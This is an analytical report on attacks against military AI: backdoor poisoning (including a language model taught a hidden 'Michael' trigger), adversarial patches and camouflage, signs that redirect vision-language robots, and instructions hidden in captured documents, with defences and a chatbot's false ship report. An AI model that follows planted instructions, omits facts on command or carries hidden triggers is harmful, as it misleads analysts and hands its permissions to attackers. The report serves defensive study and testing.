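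The Dutch team built a tool, also called AutoDetect, to find poisoned images. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds roads and trees well but makes large errors on an artificial patch. AutoDetect finds the small area with the largest error and flags the image if that error is unusually high. Given one poisoned and one clean image from the military collection, it would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

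A tool that catches 95 per cent of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones would be useful, but not accurate enough to clean a collection automatically. In a collection of 100,000 images with 100 poisoned ones, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 4,995 clean ones. People would have about 5,000 images to check instead of 100,000, and five poisoned ones would get through.

AutoDetect also performed close to chance when the patch was very small. The smallest patch gave the best attack result at 30 per cent poisoning, although Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such patches matter. The mislabelled images make it hard to tell whether the patch caused that result. The team added its patches digitally and used photographs taken mostly from the ground, so the results are only a rough guide to how a painted pattern would affect a drone's detector.

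### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the orange square example, the model learned from the ordinary launchers that the square mattered. Without them, it could have learned that all launchers were buses and ignored the square. Adding clean data to dilute the poison might therefore sometimes make a backdoor stronger.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found in several kinds of model that adding clean training data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, they put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained model misread a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 in 9.8 per cent of cases. When the team added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training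 data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. The model still almost never made this mistake on images without the patch.

In another experiment, the team told one copy of a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists alone continued to answer in English. When the team added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the second copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never in the comparison questions without that name. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German at most 4 per cent of the time.

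Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model, which in simplified form is:

effect = a × task + b × trigger

In every poisoned example, the task (writing numbers, say) and the trigger (a mention of Michael) appear together. Any weights a for the task and b for the trigger fit these examples if they sum to 1, and training tends to give most of the weight to the task. Mentioning Michael in an ordinary conversation is then unlikely to change the model's behaviour much. Clean examples include the task without the trigger or the effect, so adding them pushes a towards 0 and b towards 1. The trigger then accounts for the whole effect.

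An army's engineers might check purchased images by training a model on them alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding the army's own clean images. It would be safer to check the full mixture that the final model will learn from. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger, and it needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. The models tested were small, and no one has published a test of the effect on military images.

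### False data in a working system

Poisoning has to happen before or during training. A poisoned model stays wrong in every copy until someone repairs or replaces it, even if the data it analyses is corrected. Live-data corruption plants false information in the data a working system analyses. It can take effect immediately, but it ends when someone finds and deletes the false entry. An army whose ship-tracking database contained false positions would therefore need to correct the database, because retraining the model would not remove them.

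*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that decision-support systems are becoming more exposed to such corruption because they work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public information. According to the part of the article that Homeland Security Newswire republished in November, AI also helps the enemy by producing fake images and documents in bulk. In one of the article's examples, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system had combined secret and public data. The example shows that mixed data can mislead analysts, but it isn't evidence that an enemy planted anything.

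Adding data sources can increase the risk of poisoning, but it can also protect a system. If a false ship position conflicts with a satellite image and a radar track, software that compares all three can flag it. Adding sources increases the risk mainly when the system accepts each one without checking it, or when several rely on the same false original.

Falsified ship positions are a real example of live-data corruption. Large vessels carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and location, and crews can make it broadcast false ones. Criminals have long done this to hide their movements. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Under the Radar* reports that Russia, China and Iran have begun doing the same, with increasingly complex methods, partly to help their merchant ships evade sanctions. A system that relied on these signals would put ships in the wrong place, even if nobody had tampered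 with its software.

Public information is often too useful to exclude. In Kabul in 2014, Mary O'Brien, then an Air Force intelligence officer, used Twitter to locate an explosion near her base and estimate casualties before any official report. O'Brien, now a retired lieutenant general, recounted this in October 2026 while warning that false information from outside has become a bigger threat than leaks. She cited research that found 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content in the first week of the recent escalation with Iran, according to SC Media's *The Flip*. The figure comes from a company she advises, and most of the content was probably aimed at people rather than military software.

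### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, is the best-known attempt to influence AI by filling the internet with text. ExecutiveGov cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes a coordinated effort to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. Hershkovitz adds that the network got material into some language editions of Wikipedia, where AI companies may collect it as training data. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that popular chatbots cited websites associated with the network.

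A company may train a chatbot on text like this, which is poisoning, or the chatbot may look it up while answering a question, which is live-data corruption. The citations are better evidence of live-data corruption, since a chatbot that cites a web page has usually just retrieved it. They don't show that the network has changed what any model learned, and there is no public evidence that it has affected a military system.

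Changing a model's general account of the war in Ukraine with propaganda articles would probably take far more than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. They used a rare trigger phrase that nothing in the clean text contradicted, while articles about the war compete with a huge number of others on the same subject. An attacker who wanted a false answer only in response to an unusual phrase might have an easier job.

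### Whether an enemy can reach the data

Classified training data is far harder to reach than Wikipedia, because an enemy would need to break into the system that holds it or have help from an insider. Liezenga and colleagues think strict security makes it unlikely that an enemy could digitally alter the images a military system analyses. This is one reason they chose an attack whose trigger someone could print and attach to a tank.

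The protection is weaker for data and models that engineers bring in from outside. According to Liezenga and colleagues, building a military detector without public datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. Hershkovitz writes that defence and intelligence agencies often start from a public model and train it further on their own data. An enemy who had poisoned the public model could therefore influence the classified one without entering a secret network.

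Armed forces also buy a lot of data. According to an opinion article in Via Satellite (2025), defence systems increasingly use commercial satellite images both to train models and as live input, often through cloud services, so someone who corrupted the supplier's images could affect both. The Brennan Center, a research institute at New York University, reports that Maven also searches information from data brokers and social media. These sources are more relevant to live-data corruption than to poisoning, because Maven can analyse a source without being trained on it.

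Commercial language models are the hardest case to assess. They learn partly from public text, and the military did not control how the companies selected it. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argued that using such models gives an enemy more ways to attack military systems, and that it may be necessary to keep military AI separate from them. In May 2026, however, the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose advanced models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, War on the Rocks reported.

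An insider could get around most of these barriers. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wants the United States to poison rivals' military AI covertly. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he calls compromising a rival's engineer the most reliable method, but also the hardest and riskiest. He expects rivals to try the same and considers the US particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. The article is his personal opinion and is not evidence that the US has such a programme.

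The claim that military data is too well guarded to poison is fairly convincing for classified images but much less so for public models and purchased data. But an attacker who plants text on the internet still doesn't know whether a company will collect it, which model the military will choose, or what further training will follow. The attacker also has to get the trigger in front of the finished model. An enemy can do this with a visual trigger by painting a pattern on its own tanks. A text trigger is harder to deliver because the enemy can't easily type a phrase into an American officer's computer, and would have to hope that the phrase appeared in a document the officer gave the model.

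### Defences and their limits

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, with other American agencies and foreign partners, published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting data throughout the life of an AI system. It recommends tracking the origin of data and using digital signatures to verify changes, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025). In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cyber security agency CISA encouraged defence contractors and the owners of national security systems to review the guide, but did not require them to follow it. A March 2026 guide extends the advice to suppliers. It recommends that buyers use its list of risks when they question vendors and set requirements, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

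Good records make it harder to swap a file unnoticed and help engineers find all the data from a supplier who later proves untrustworthy. They can't show that the data wasn't misleading to begin with. O'Brien said, "Integrity means not altered. It has never meant true." For example, a photograph of a scene staged by the enemy has a genuine origin. Records are even less useful for public text, since knowing which website it came from may reveal little about who wrote it or why.

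Filtering searches the data itself for suspicious examples, as AutoDetect does. It works best when an engineer knows roughly what to look for, such as a patch of a certain size or a document that ends in gibberish. It could fail badly on data like Clarke and colleagues' poisoned number lists, which looked like any other lists of numbers and contained no German.

Engineers can also search a finished model for triggers, usually by looking for a small change that makes it give the same wrong label to many different images. In a normal model, it should take a large change to get every launcher, truck and tank labeled as a bus. If a small square is enough, the engineers have probably found a backdoor. This method doesn't require the training data, so it suits models bought from someone else, provided the seller hands over the model's weights. But the engineers have to guess what kind of trigger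 to look for, and in a language model it could be any phrase or combination of phrases. Hershkovitz warns that examining models is expensive and may miss a small but well-placed distortion.

Retraining on clean data may weaken a backdoor even if nobody has found it. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the backdoor that made the model switch to German faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. This doesn't contradict Clarke and colleagues, who mostly mixed clean and poisoned data in the same training run. Removing suspect data and then retraining is safer for an army than trying to dilute the data with clean examples. Training a new model from scratch would be more reliable, but the engineers would need to know which data to trust, and a military customer can't do it for a commercial language model that only its maker can rebuild.

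The defences work better in combination because they fail for different reasons. A unit could run two detectors trained on data from separate suppliers and send every disagreement to an analyst. An enemy would then have to poison both with the same trigger. But this requires building, testing and updating a second model, and it gives analysts extra work whenever the detectors disagree for reasons other than poisoning. Hershkovitz also advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will succeed and to practise making decisions with AI output that is plausible but unreliable.

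### No public case in a fielded military model

No one has publicly documented the poisoning of a military model in service. Hershkovitz describes poisoning as a method that is now practical, but none of his four examples involves such a model. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to behave badly by talking to it. In 2023, researchers showed how someone could corrupt Wikipedia and a large public image collection that AI developers use. In a 2018 study, researchers altered medical data to make a model recommend wrong doses of the drug warfarin. The fourth example is the Pravda network. These cases show that poisoning works on some civilian systems, but his discussion of the military is mostly about what could happen.

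The lack of a known case of a poisoned military model is weak evidence that none exists. Backdoors are hard to notice, and both an army that found one and the enemy that planted it would have reason to keep it secret. Still, public experiments give no reason to think it is easy to poison a target detector reliably and without being noticed, and the only such experiment on military vehicles mostly failed.

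A larger version of the Dutch experiment would help most. Researchers could keep a few hundred poisoned images fixed and increase the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000, using aerial photographs and patches physically attached to vehicles. If the attack still had a high success rate while the detector passed its ordinary tests, the danger to military models would be much greater than the present results suggest. If the attack stopped working as clean images were added, large datasets would offer real protection.

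A company could test this on a language model by planting harmless documents with a secret trigger in the text it collects, then checking whether the backdoor survives filtering and all later training. This would cover the steps Souly and colleagues left out. SABER is unlikely to show whether poisoning works on language models, which it excludes, or on the vehicle's AI, because DARPA doesn't promise that the vehicle's engineers will train on any data the red team corrupts.

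The Pentagon could also test how well its inspectors detect backdoors. One team would put backdoors into copies of real military models, leave other copies clean, and ask a second team to identify the altered ones. If the inspectors found 20 out of 20 backdoors and wrongly flagged few clean copies, they could be 95 per cent confident of catching at least 86 per cent of backdoors of that kind. They could then examine the models already in service, and finding nothing would be evidence that those models had no such backdoors.

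## Can altered scenes and hidden instructions fool AI in the field?

An evasion attack changes what a model's sensors record without altering the model, whereas an enemy who wants to poison a model has to reach it before it goes into service.

### How an attacker calculates the change

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the model's numbers θ to make the error small. An evasion attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image to make the error large:

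maximise ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) over every δ in Δ

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, f gives the model's output and ℓ measures the error, as in the formula for poisoning. The change δ slightly raises or lowers each number in the image. Δ is the set of permitted changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than 2 per cent or those that affect only the roof of a truck. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the picture of the truck with one of a field.

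Tiny changes to an image can cause a large error because there are so many of them. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers. Suppose a barely visible change to any one of them raises the error by 0.00001. If the attacker changes them all, each in the harmful direction, the error rises by about 12. For many classifiers, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so an error of 12 means a probability below one in 100,000. Random noise of the same strength raises the error much less, because about half of its changes reduce the error and roughly cancel the other half.

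An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the harmful direction for every pixel at once, using the same mathematics that adjusts θ during training. The simple addition above holds only for small changes, so the attacker changes the pixels slightly, recalculates the directions and repeats.

### From an edited image to a printed patch

An enemy can rarely edit the image inside a drone's camera, but it can stick a printed pattern, or patch, on a vehicle. The same patch then has to work in every image anyone takes of it. It has to survive the printer and the camera's noise, as well as changes in distance, angle and light, according to *AdvScene* (2026). Attackers therefore look for the patch that causes the largest error on average:

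maximise E[ℓ(f(A(x, p, t); θ), y)] over every p in P

Here p is the patch, P is the set of patches that a printer can reproduce and that fit on the vehicle, and t is one set of viewing conditions, such as a height of 40 metres in evening light with slight blur. A(x, p, t) is the image x with the patch added, as a camera would record it under conditions t, and E is the average over many images and conditions.

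A patch that has to work everywhere is usually weaker than one made for a single view. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested both kinds in simulated aerial images, using a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. Patches in printable colours, each calculated for one image, succeeded in all 24 images tested, while a single patch meant for every vehicle and view succeeded in 42 per cent of them.

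Patches also become less effective as the camera gets higher. Shrestha and colleagues designed theirs for images in which each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a patch 2 metres wide was only about 36 pixels across and finer detail was lost. With the camera almost directly overhead, the patch succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but only 3.6 per cent of the time from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical. An attack drone eventually comes close to its target, but a person or a program may already have selected that target by then.

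### Attacking a model nobody outside can inspect

Calculating a patch requires the target model's parameters, θ, which armed forces keep secret. An attacker without them can download or train a similar model, calculate the patch against that, and hope it also works on the real one. It often does, because models trained on similar pictures rely on similar features.

*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) describes a car camouflage designed against one detector and tested on five others. In simulation, it succeeded 83 to 99 per cent of the time. Random textures succeeded 22 to 47 per cent of the time, so some of the effect came simply from the car looking odd.

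*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, reports a similar result with patterns that look more like military camouflage. The researchers put splinter patterns in standard camouflage colours on simulated people. The best pattern cut a detector's score from 0.70 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect, and patterns calculated against one version of the YOLO detector also worked on other versions. Changing the colours of the shapes removed most of the effect. Fading or mud might do the same to a real uniform, but the researchers did not print any of the patterns.

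Printed patches seem to carry over less well. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes patches that worked on real people in most conditions when the attacker had the target model. Against unfamiliar models, the physical results were "not good enough to be reported". A military detector trained on secret images may differ even more from any model an enemy can download. But engineers often build such detectors from public models, which could leave them with weaknesses that an attacker can study.

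### Tests with real objects

In the best-known outdoor test, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on or around three real cars and filmed them from above. The patches lowered the detector's scores for the cars by a quarter to four-fifths, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch. A patch hides a car only if the score falls below the minimum set for counting as a detection.

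Du and colleagues also found that patches on the ground around a car worked best in simulation, but patches on the roof worked best outdoors. In new simulations reported in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) also found that ground patches worked best. They suggest that small errors in placement spoil a ground patch outdoors, while a roof patch moves with the car. Their paper reuses the 2021 outdoor figures, so it isn't a second field test.

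Printing an adversarial patch can undo much of its effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches added digitally to images cut one detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55. When the researchers printed the patches and placed them in the scene, the average was 0.88.

*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of the newer tests to military conditions. The team, led from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, put printed foam boards 1.2 metres square on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from drones with visible and infrared cameras. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so a printed pattern also appears in a thermal image as warm and cool areas. The team photographed coloured boards with both cameras, trained a small model to predict each colour's thermal brightness, then searched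 for one pattern that would mislead the detector in both kinds of image. They report that it worked across different distances, angles and scenes. The thermal part of the attack needs sunlight, so it should fade at night.

Most other recent "physical" tests on vehicles used scale models. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a camouflaged 1:18 scale car evaded several types of detector 66 to 73 per cent of the time, at various angles and distances. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 per cent success, but it used 3D-printed cars 18 centimetres long, projected backgrounds and very few images.

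Shrestha and colleagues also tested their printed patch on two die-cast model vehicles, taking 21 pairs of photographs from distances equivalent to the simulated heights. The detector found the vehicle every time. They calculate that the patch's true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, so the test does not rule out the 12.1 per cent they had expected from simulation. That limit is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven poses. If repeated photographs of one pose added no information, the limit would be about 35 per cent. The patch did hide the vehicle in one photograph taken from closer than the range they had set.

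These results make it likely that a patch can hide a vehicle from a known detector at close range and a favourable angle. They are much weaker evidence that a patch could hide a full-size military truck from an unfamiliar detector on a drone hundreds of metres away.

### Signs that redirect a robot

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words. A drone might use one to determine from a photograph which of two roofs is safer to land on. Because the model can read text in images, an attacker can try to mislead it with ordinary writing instead of a calculated pattern, which is a form of prompt injection.

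Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed such signs automatically in *CHAI*, a study with funding from the US Air Force's research office. First, a language model proposed short phrases, then proposed more based on which ones had worked on the target model. A search program then tried combinations of phrase and colour, kept the most successful, and concentrated on similar ones. The team did not need access to the target model's internal workings, but they knew its task and the instructions its operators had given it.

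The team attacked GPT-4o, a commercial model, and InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download. The first three rows below give the results on images that the team had not used to design the signs. The "no sign" figures show how often the model chose the attacker's preferred answer when no sign was present.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
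| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a particular police car from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving decisions from street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small real robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small real robot, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the images used for the design, GPT-4o's figures were almost the same: 72.8 per cent for landing, 92 per cent for the police car and 81.8 per cent for driving. In a separate flight simulation, the drone always chose a clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to a roof covered in debris in 92 per cent of runs. That is higher than the landing figure for still images, but the runs all repeated one flight path towards the same two roofs.

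The small robot was the only real machine tested, and no real drone flew. Another robot blocked its path, and the attack succeeded if the model commanded it to continue instead of stopping. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The figures count the model's commands in response to photographs from the robot's camera.

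Wording mattered most, but appearance also had an effect. In the landing task, well-chosen words worked 25.5 per cent of the time in plain colours and 72.8 per cent of the time once the search had also chosen the colours. For the police car, plain lettering worked nearly as well as the final design. An enemy might therefore be able to fool a drone with little more than painted words and a good guess about what it is looking for.

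GPT-4o is several generations older than OpenAI's current models, which may be better at ignoring such signs, but greater ability does not guarantee this. The signs carried over to new images better with GPT-4o than with InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better reading. An ordinary target detector is safe from this attack because it only produces boxes and labels and cannot follow a written order.

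### Instructions hidden in documents

Armed forces already use language models to read documents, a task with the same weakness. A language model receives its user's request and the document as one piece of text. Developers can mark where the document begins and train the model not to follow instructions inside it, but this training creates only a tendency, which nothing in the model's structure enforces. A sentence in the document that resembles an instruction may therefore change what the model does.

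Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise 200 files from a captured laptop. The enemy has added an instruction to one of them for any AI reading it to leave out references to a certain bridge. If the model follows the instruction, the analyst gets a fluent summary that doesn't mention the bridge. Live-data corruption would require the enemy to invent false facts about the bridge, which might conflict with other reports, whereas an omission creates no such conflict.

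Captured and public documents are a convenient way to deliver hidden instructions because the enemy writes them and analysts carry them into the closed network themselves. The attacker also doesn't need a high success rate. If each planted instruction had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 200 worked. The attempts would not be independent, since a model that ignores one instruction will probably ignore similar ones, but varying the instructions would help the attacker.

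If an assistant only writes summaries, a hidden instruction can at worst produce a misleading text, which a person can check against the originals. An agent can also take actions such as sending messages, changing a database or starting another program. An attacker who takes control of an agent through a hidden instruction can use whatever permissions the agent has. Hegseth's Agent Network project, which extends to strikes, would make those permissions much more valuable to an enemy.

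There appears to be no public case of an enemy using prompt injection against a military AI assistant. The attack requires no new technology, though, and a planted sentence, unlike a printed patch, does not lose detail with distance or bad light.

### Striped trucks and inflatable launchers

In 2026, photographs from Ukraine began to show Russian army trucks covered in bold stripes or blotches, down to the tyres. The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships. The drone warfare expert James Patton Rogers thinks the purpose is "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting", according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*. A Russian blogger claims more specifically that the stripes are meant to confuse the AI that guides American-made Hornet drones in the last part of their flight.

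Stripes could work without any calculation, as a deliberate form of distribution shift, because a model trained on green trucks may not recognise a zebra-striped one. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said that an AI "may not realize what it is looking at" (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, 2026). But AI experts told Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, that no vivid pattern will work for long. Ukrainian engineers can photograph the trucks, or add stripes to pictures of old ones, and retrain the model.

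The paint's effect also depends on what the drone's AI does. Russia and Ukraine have worked since at least mid-2023 on machine vision that memorises the image of a target and tracks it as it moves, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Once a pilot has picked out a truck, the software does not need to recognise it as a truck, and high-contrast stripes might even make it easier to follow. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* suggests that the paint is more likely to help while a drone is searching for targets by itself. It also notes that a person still supervises the critical decisions on many AI-assisted drones.

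That person will probably spot a striped truck sooner than a green one, which is the main objection to the stripes in Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026). Fast Company also calls the paint useless against thermal cameras. That claim is too strong for a sunny day, given what Long and colleagues found about printed colours, though paint would not hide an engine's heat.

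No public figures compare the losses of striped and ordinary trucks. The evidence was inconclusive even for ships, which sailed in large numbers. British figures from 1918, cited by Fast Company, show that submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47 per cent of sailings and plain ones on 1.12 per cent. Among ships hit by torpedoes, 43 per cent of the painted ones sank, compared with 54 per cent of the plain ones. The navy may have painted the ships that faced the most danger, so the paint didn't necessarily cause either difference.

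There is better evidence for decoys, but most of it is about fooling people rather than AI. UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* reports that Russian drone crews have struck Viktor Talanov's inflatable launchers, which cost a fraction of the real thing, and published the videos as victories. Russia has put mock missiles on Shahed attack drones so that Ukraine wastes interceptors on them, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk because the Russians were listening.

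A good decoy should fool a target detector as well, because the detector labels things that look like launchers. A convincing inflatable gets that label even when the model is working perfectly. The decoy guns in the Gobi Desert exercise may have worked this way.

Jamming could make the other tricks more effective. When the radio link fails, the drone loses the pilot who would have recognised a striped truck at a glance, and has to rely on software that may not recognise it. Jamming does not confuse the machine vision itself, since the drone's camera needs no radio link to take pictures.

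### Defences and what they cost

Adding a second kind of sensor makes it harder for an enemy to hide. If a camera and a thermal sensor each missed 40 per cent of disguised trucks, and their mistakes were independent, a system that reported a truck when either sensor found one would miss 16 per cent. If each sensor also raised a false alarm on 5 per cent of empty scenes, the combined rate would be nearly 10 per cent, so analysts would have about twice as many false alarms to check. The extra sensor also adds weight and expense, which matter on a small, disposable drone.

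The benefit shrinks if one disguise affects both sensors, as Long and colleagues intended theirs to do. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes a patch that changes how much heat a surface appears to give off. The patch defeated a thermal detector in 81 per cent of cases on test images. Radar would be harder to deceive with paint, but a metal-covered decoy could produce an echo.

Engineers can also train a model on attacked images with the correct labels. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* compared five defences in simulation. Training on attacked images worked best, but it only reduced the camouflage's success rate from 89.8 to 75.6 per cent. Blurring the image slightly reduced the rate to 85.2 per cent, and blanking out parts of it did not help. This training takes more computing, because engineers must generate new attacks as the model changes.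 It can also make the model less accurate on ordinary images, a trade-off that worries Saltini. It should work much better against a fixed set of stripes than against an enemy who keeps recalculating them.

Another approach is to find the patch and remove it before the detector processes the image. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested such filters with 30 printed patches and 540 photographs. One filter that had done well on digital images sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them. In a military system, that fault could hide a soldier or a civilian from the operator. Woo and Lee suggest checking successive video frames for sudden changes instead, since a real truck does not vanish between frames. This check takes a little longer and would not help if the patch worked in every frame.

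Signs and hidden instructions need different protection. Burbano and colleagues point out that a robot that ignored all writing could not obey a legitimate road sign, and that checking who wrote an instruction works only where the trusted people are known in advance. An army comes closer to knowing them than a delivery company does. It can make its drones accept orders only over an encrypted link, and have an ordinary program, with no language model, check that a landing place is clear. For documents, it can have a model with no power to act read untrusted files, and require a person to approve whatever a second model does with the results. This slows the agent down, and speed was the reason for using it.

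Human review is the best defence against patterns that look strange to a person, such as stripes on a truck. It is less useful against a good decoy or a sentence missing from a summary. Review also needs time and a working link. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable keeps its link under jamming, but the cable limits where it can fly.

### Are cheaper tricks good enough?

Armies may have little reason to use patterns calculated to fool AI when simpler methods are available. Smoke and netting work against people as well as cameras, whichever AI model processes the images. An inflatable launcher makes the enemy waste a missile, whereas a patch at best makes a drone overlook one vehicle. Ordinary paint can be used without stealing the enemy's model, and it doesn't have to be redesigned when the enemy updates its software.

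Shrestha and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view because they compared their calculated patch with a plain design of the same size. Against object detectors, the calculated patch's success rate was never more than 2.6 percentage points higher than the plain design's. The plain design accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success. Studies that leave out this comparison may credit the calculated pattern with an effect that any large, odd-looking object on a roof would produce.

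Other studies found a bigger advantage. The calculated car camouflage did far better than random textures in simulation, and *AdvDyn*'s thermal pattern succeeded 41 per cent more often than a plain black patch of the same size. Once someone has calculated a pattern, printing it on a thousand nets costs little more than printing an ordinary pattern. A pattern in normal camouflage colours would also avoid the main drawback of zebra stripes, that people notice them. This could matter more as drones begin to search large areas without a pilot.

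For now, the sceptic has the stronger case on hiding vehicles. Cheap methods are already in use and do not require knowledge of the enemy's model, while calculated patterns have shown an advantage mostly in simulation or at short range. The argument does not extend to attacks on language models, because a painted sign or a planted sentence costs no more than a decoy and may require no calculation.

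### A trial that would settle it

The evidence lacks an outdoor comparison on full-size vehicles. Researchers could give identical trucks four treatments: ordinary paint, stripes, a calculated pattern, and a random pattern in the same colours as the calculated one. Drones would fly over the trucks in random order at several heights, using a detector that the pattern's designers had never had access to. The same trial could include netting and decoys, and record the cost of each method.

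The trial would need to be larger than most published so far. It would take about 93 independent passes for each treatment to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 30 per cent miss rate from a 50 per cent one. If the calculated pattern hid trucks no better than the random one, armies could treat the problem as ordinary camouflage and update their training images. If the calculated pattern did much better against an unfamiliar detector from several hundred metres, searching by AI alone would be unsafe against a capable enemy. SABER's exercises could supply part of this answer if DARPA publishes the results. Ukraine may already have some of it in drone footage of convoys that mix striped and plain trucks.

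Prompt injection would be cheaper to test. During an exercise, a red team could plant harmless instructions, such as a request to add a certain word to the summary, in a few hundred of the documents that a military AI assistant reads. The team would then count how often the model followed them, how often an agent took an action nobody had asked for, and how often the staff noticed.

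## What AI errors do to command, and whether people catch them

Staff need to notice wrong AI outputs whether or not an enemy caused them. In the best-known military case so far, which did not involve a cyber-attack, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 because an analyst had believed a chatbot's wrong output.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, revealed that an AI error nearly led the US military to intercept a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the CNN account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with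 classified intercepts and produced a finding that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.

Commanders treated the report like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation.

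The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first, because an official format makes an answer look like something trained people have checked, not like a suggestion in a chat window. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that military decision-makers are used to treating the format as reliable. They trust it because an analyst normally has to weigh the sources before filling it in, but a language model can produce the same layout and tone without anyone weighing the sources.

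CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii where the intelligence originated responded to its questions. The many other reports of the incident repeat CNN's without independent confirmation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The chatbot's access to classified intercepts suggests it was a government system, but the difference may be small, because a former senior official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", according to the Hindustan Times.

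One source said that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have responded. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address. China protested furiously, but the two countries did not go to war. The bombing also shows that people make such errors without AI, and that their colleagues don't always catch them in time.

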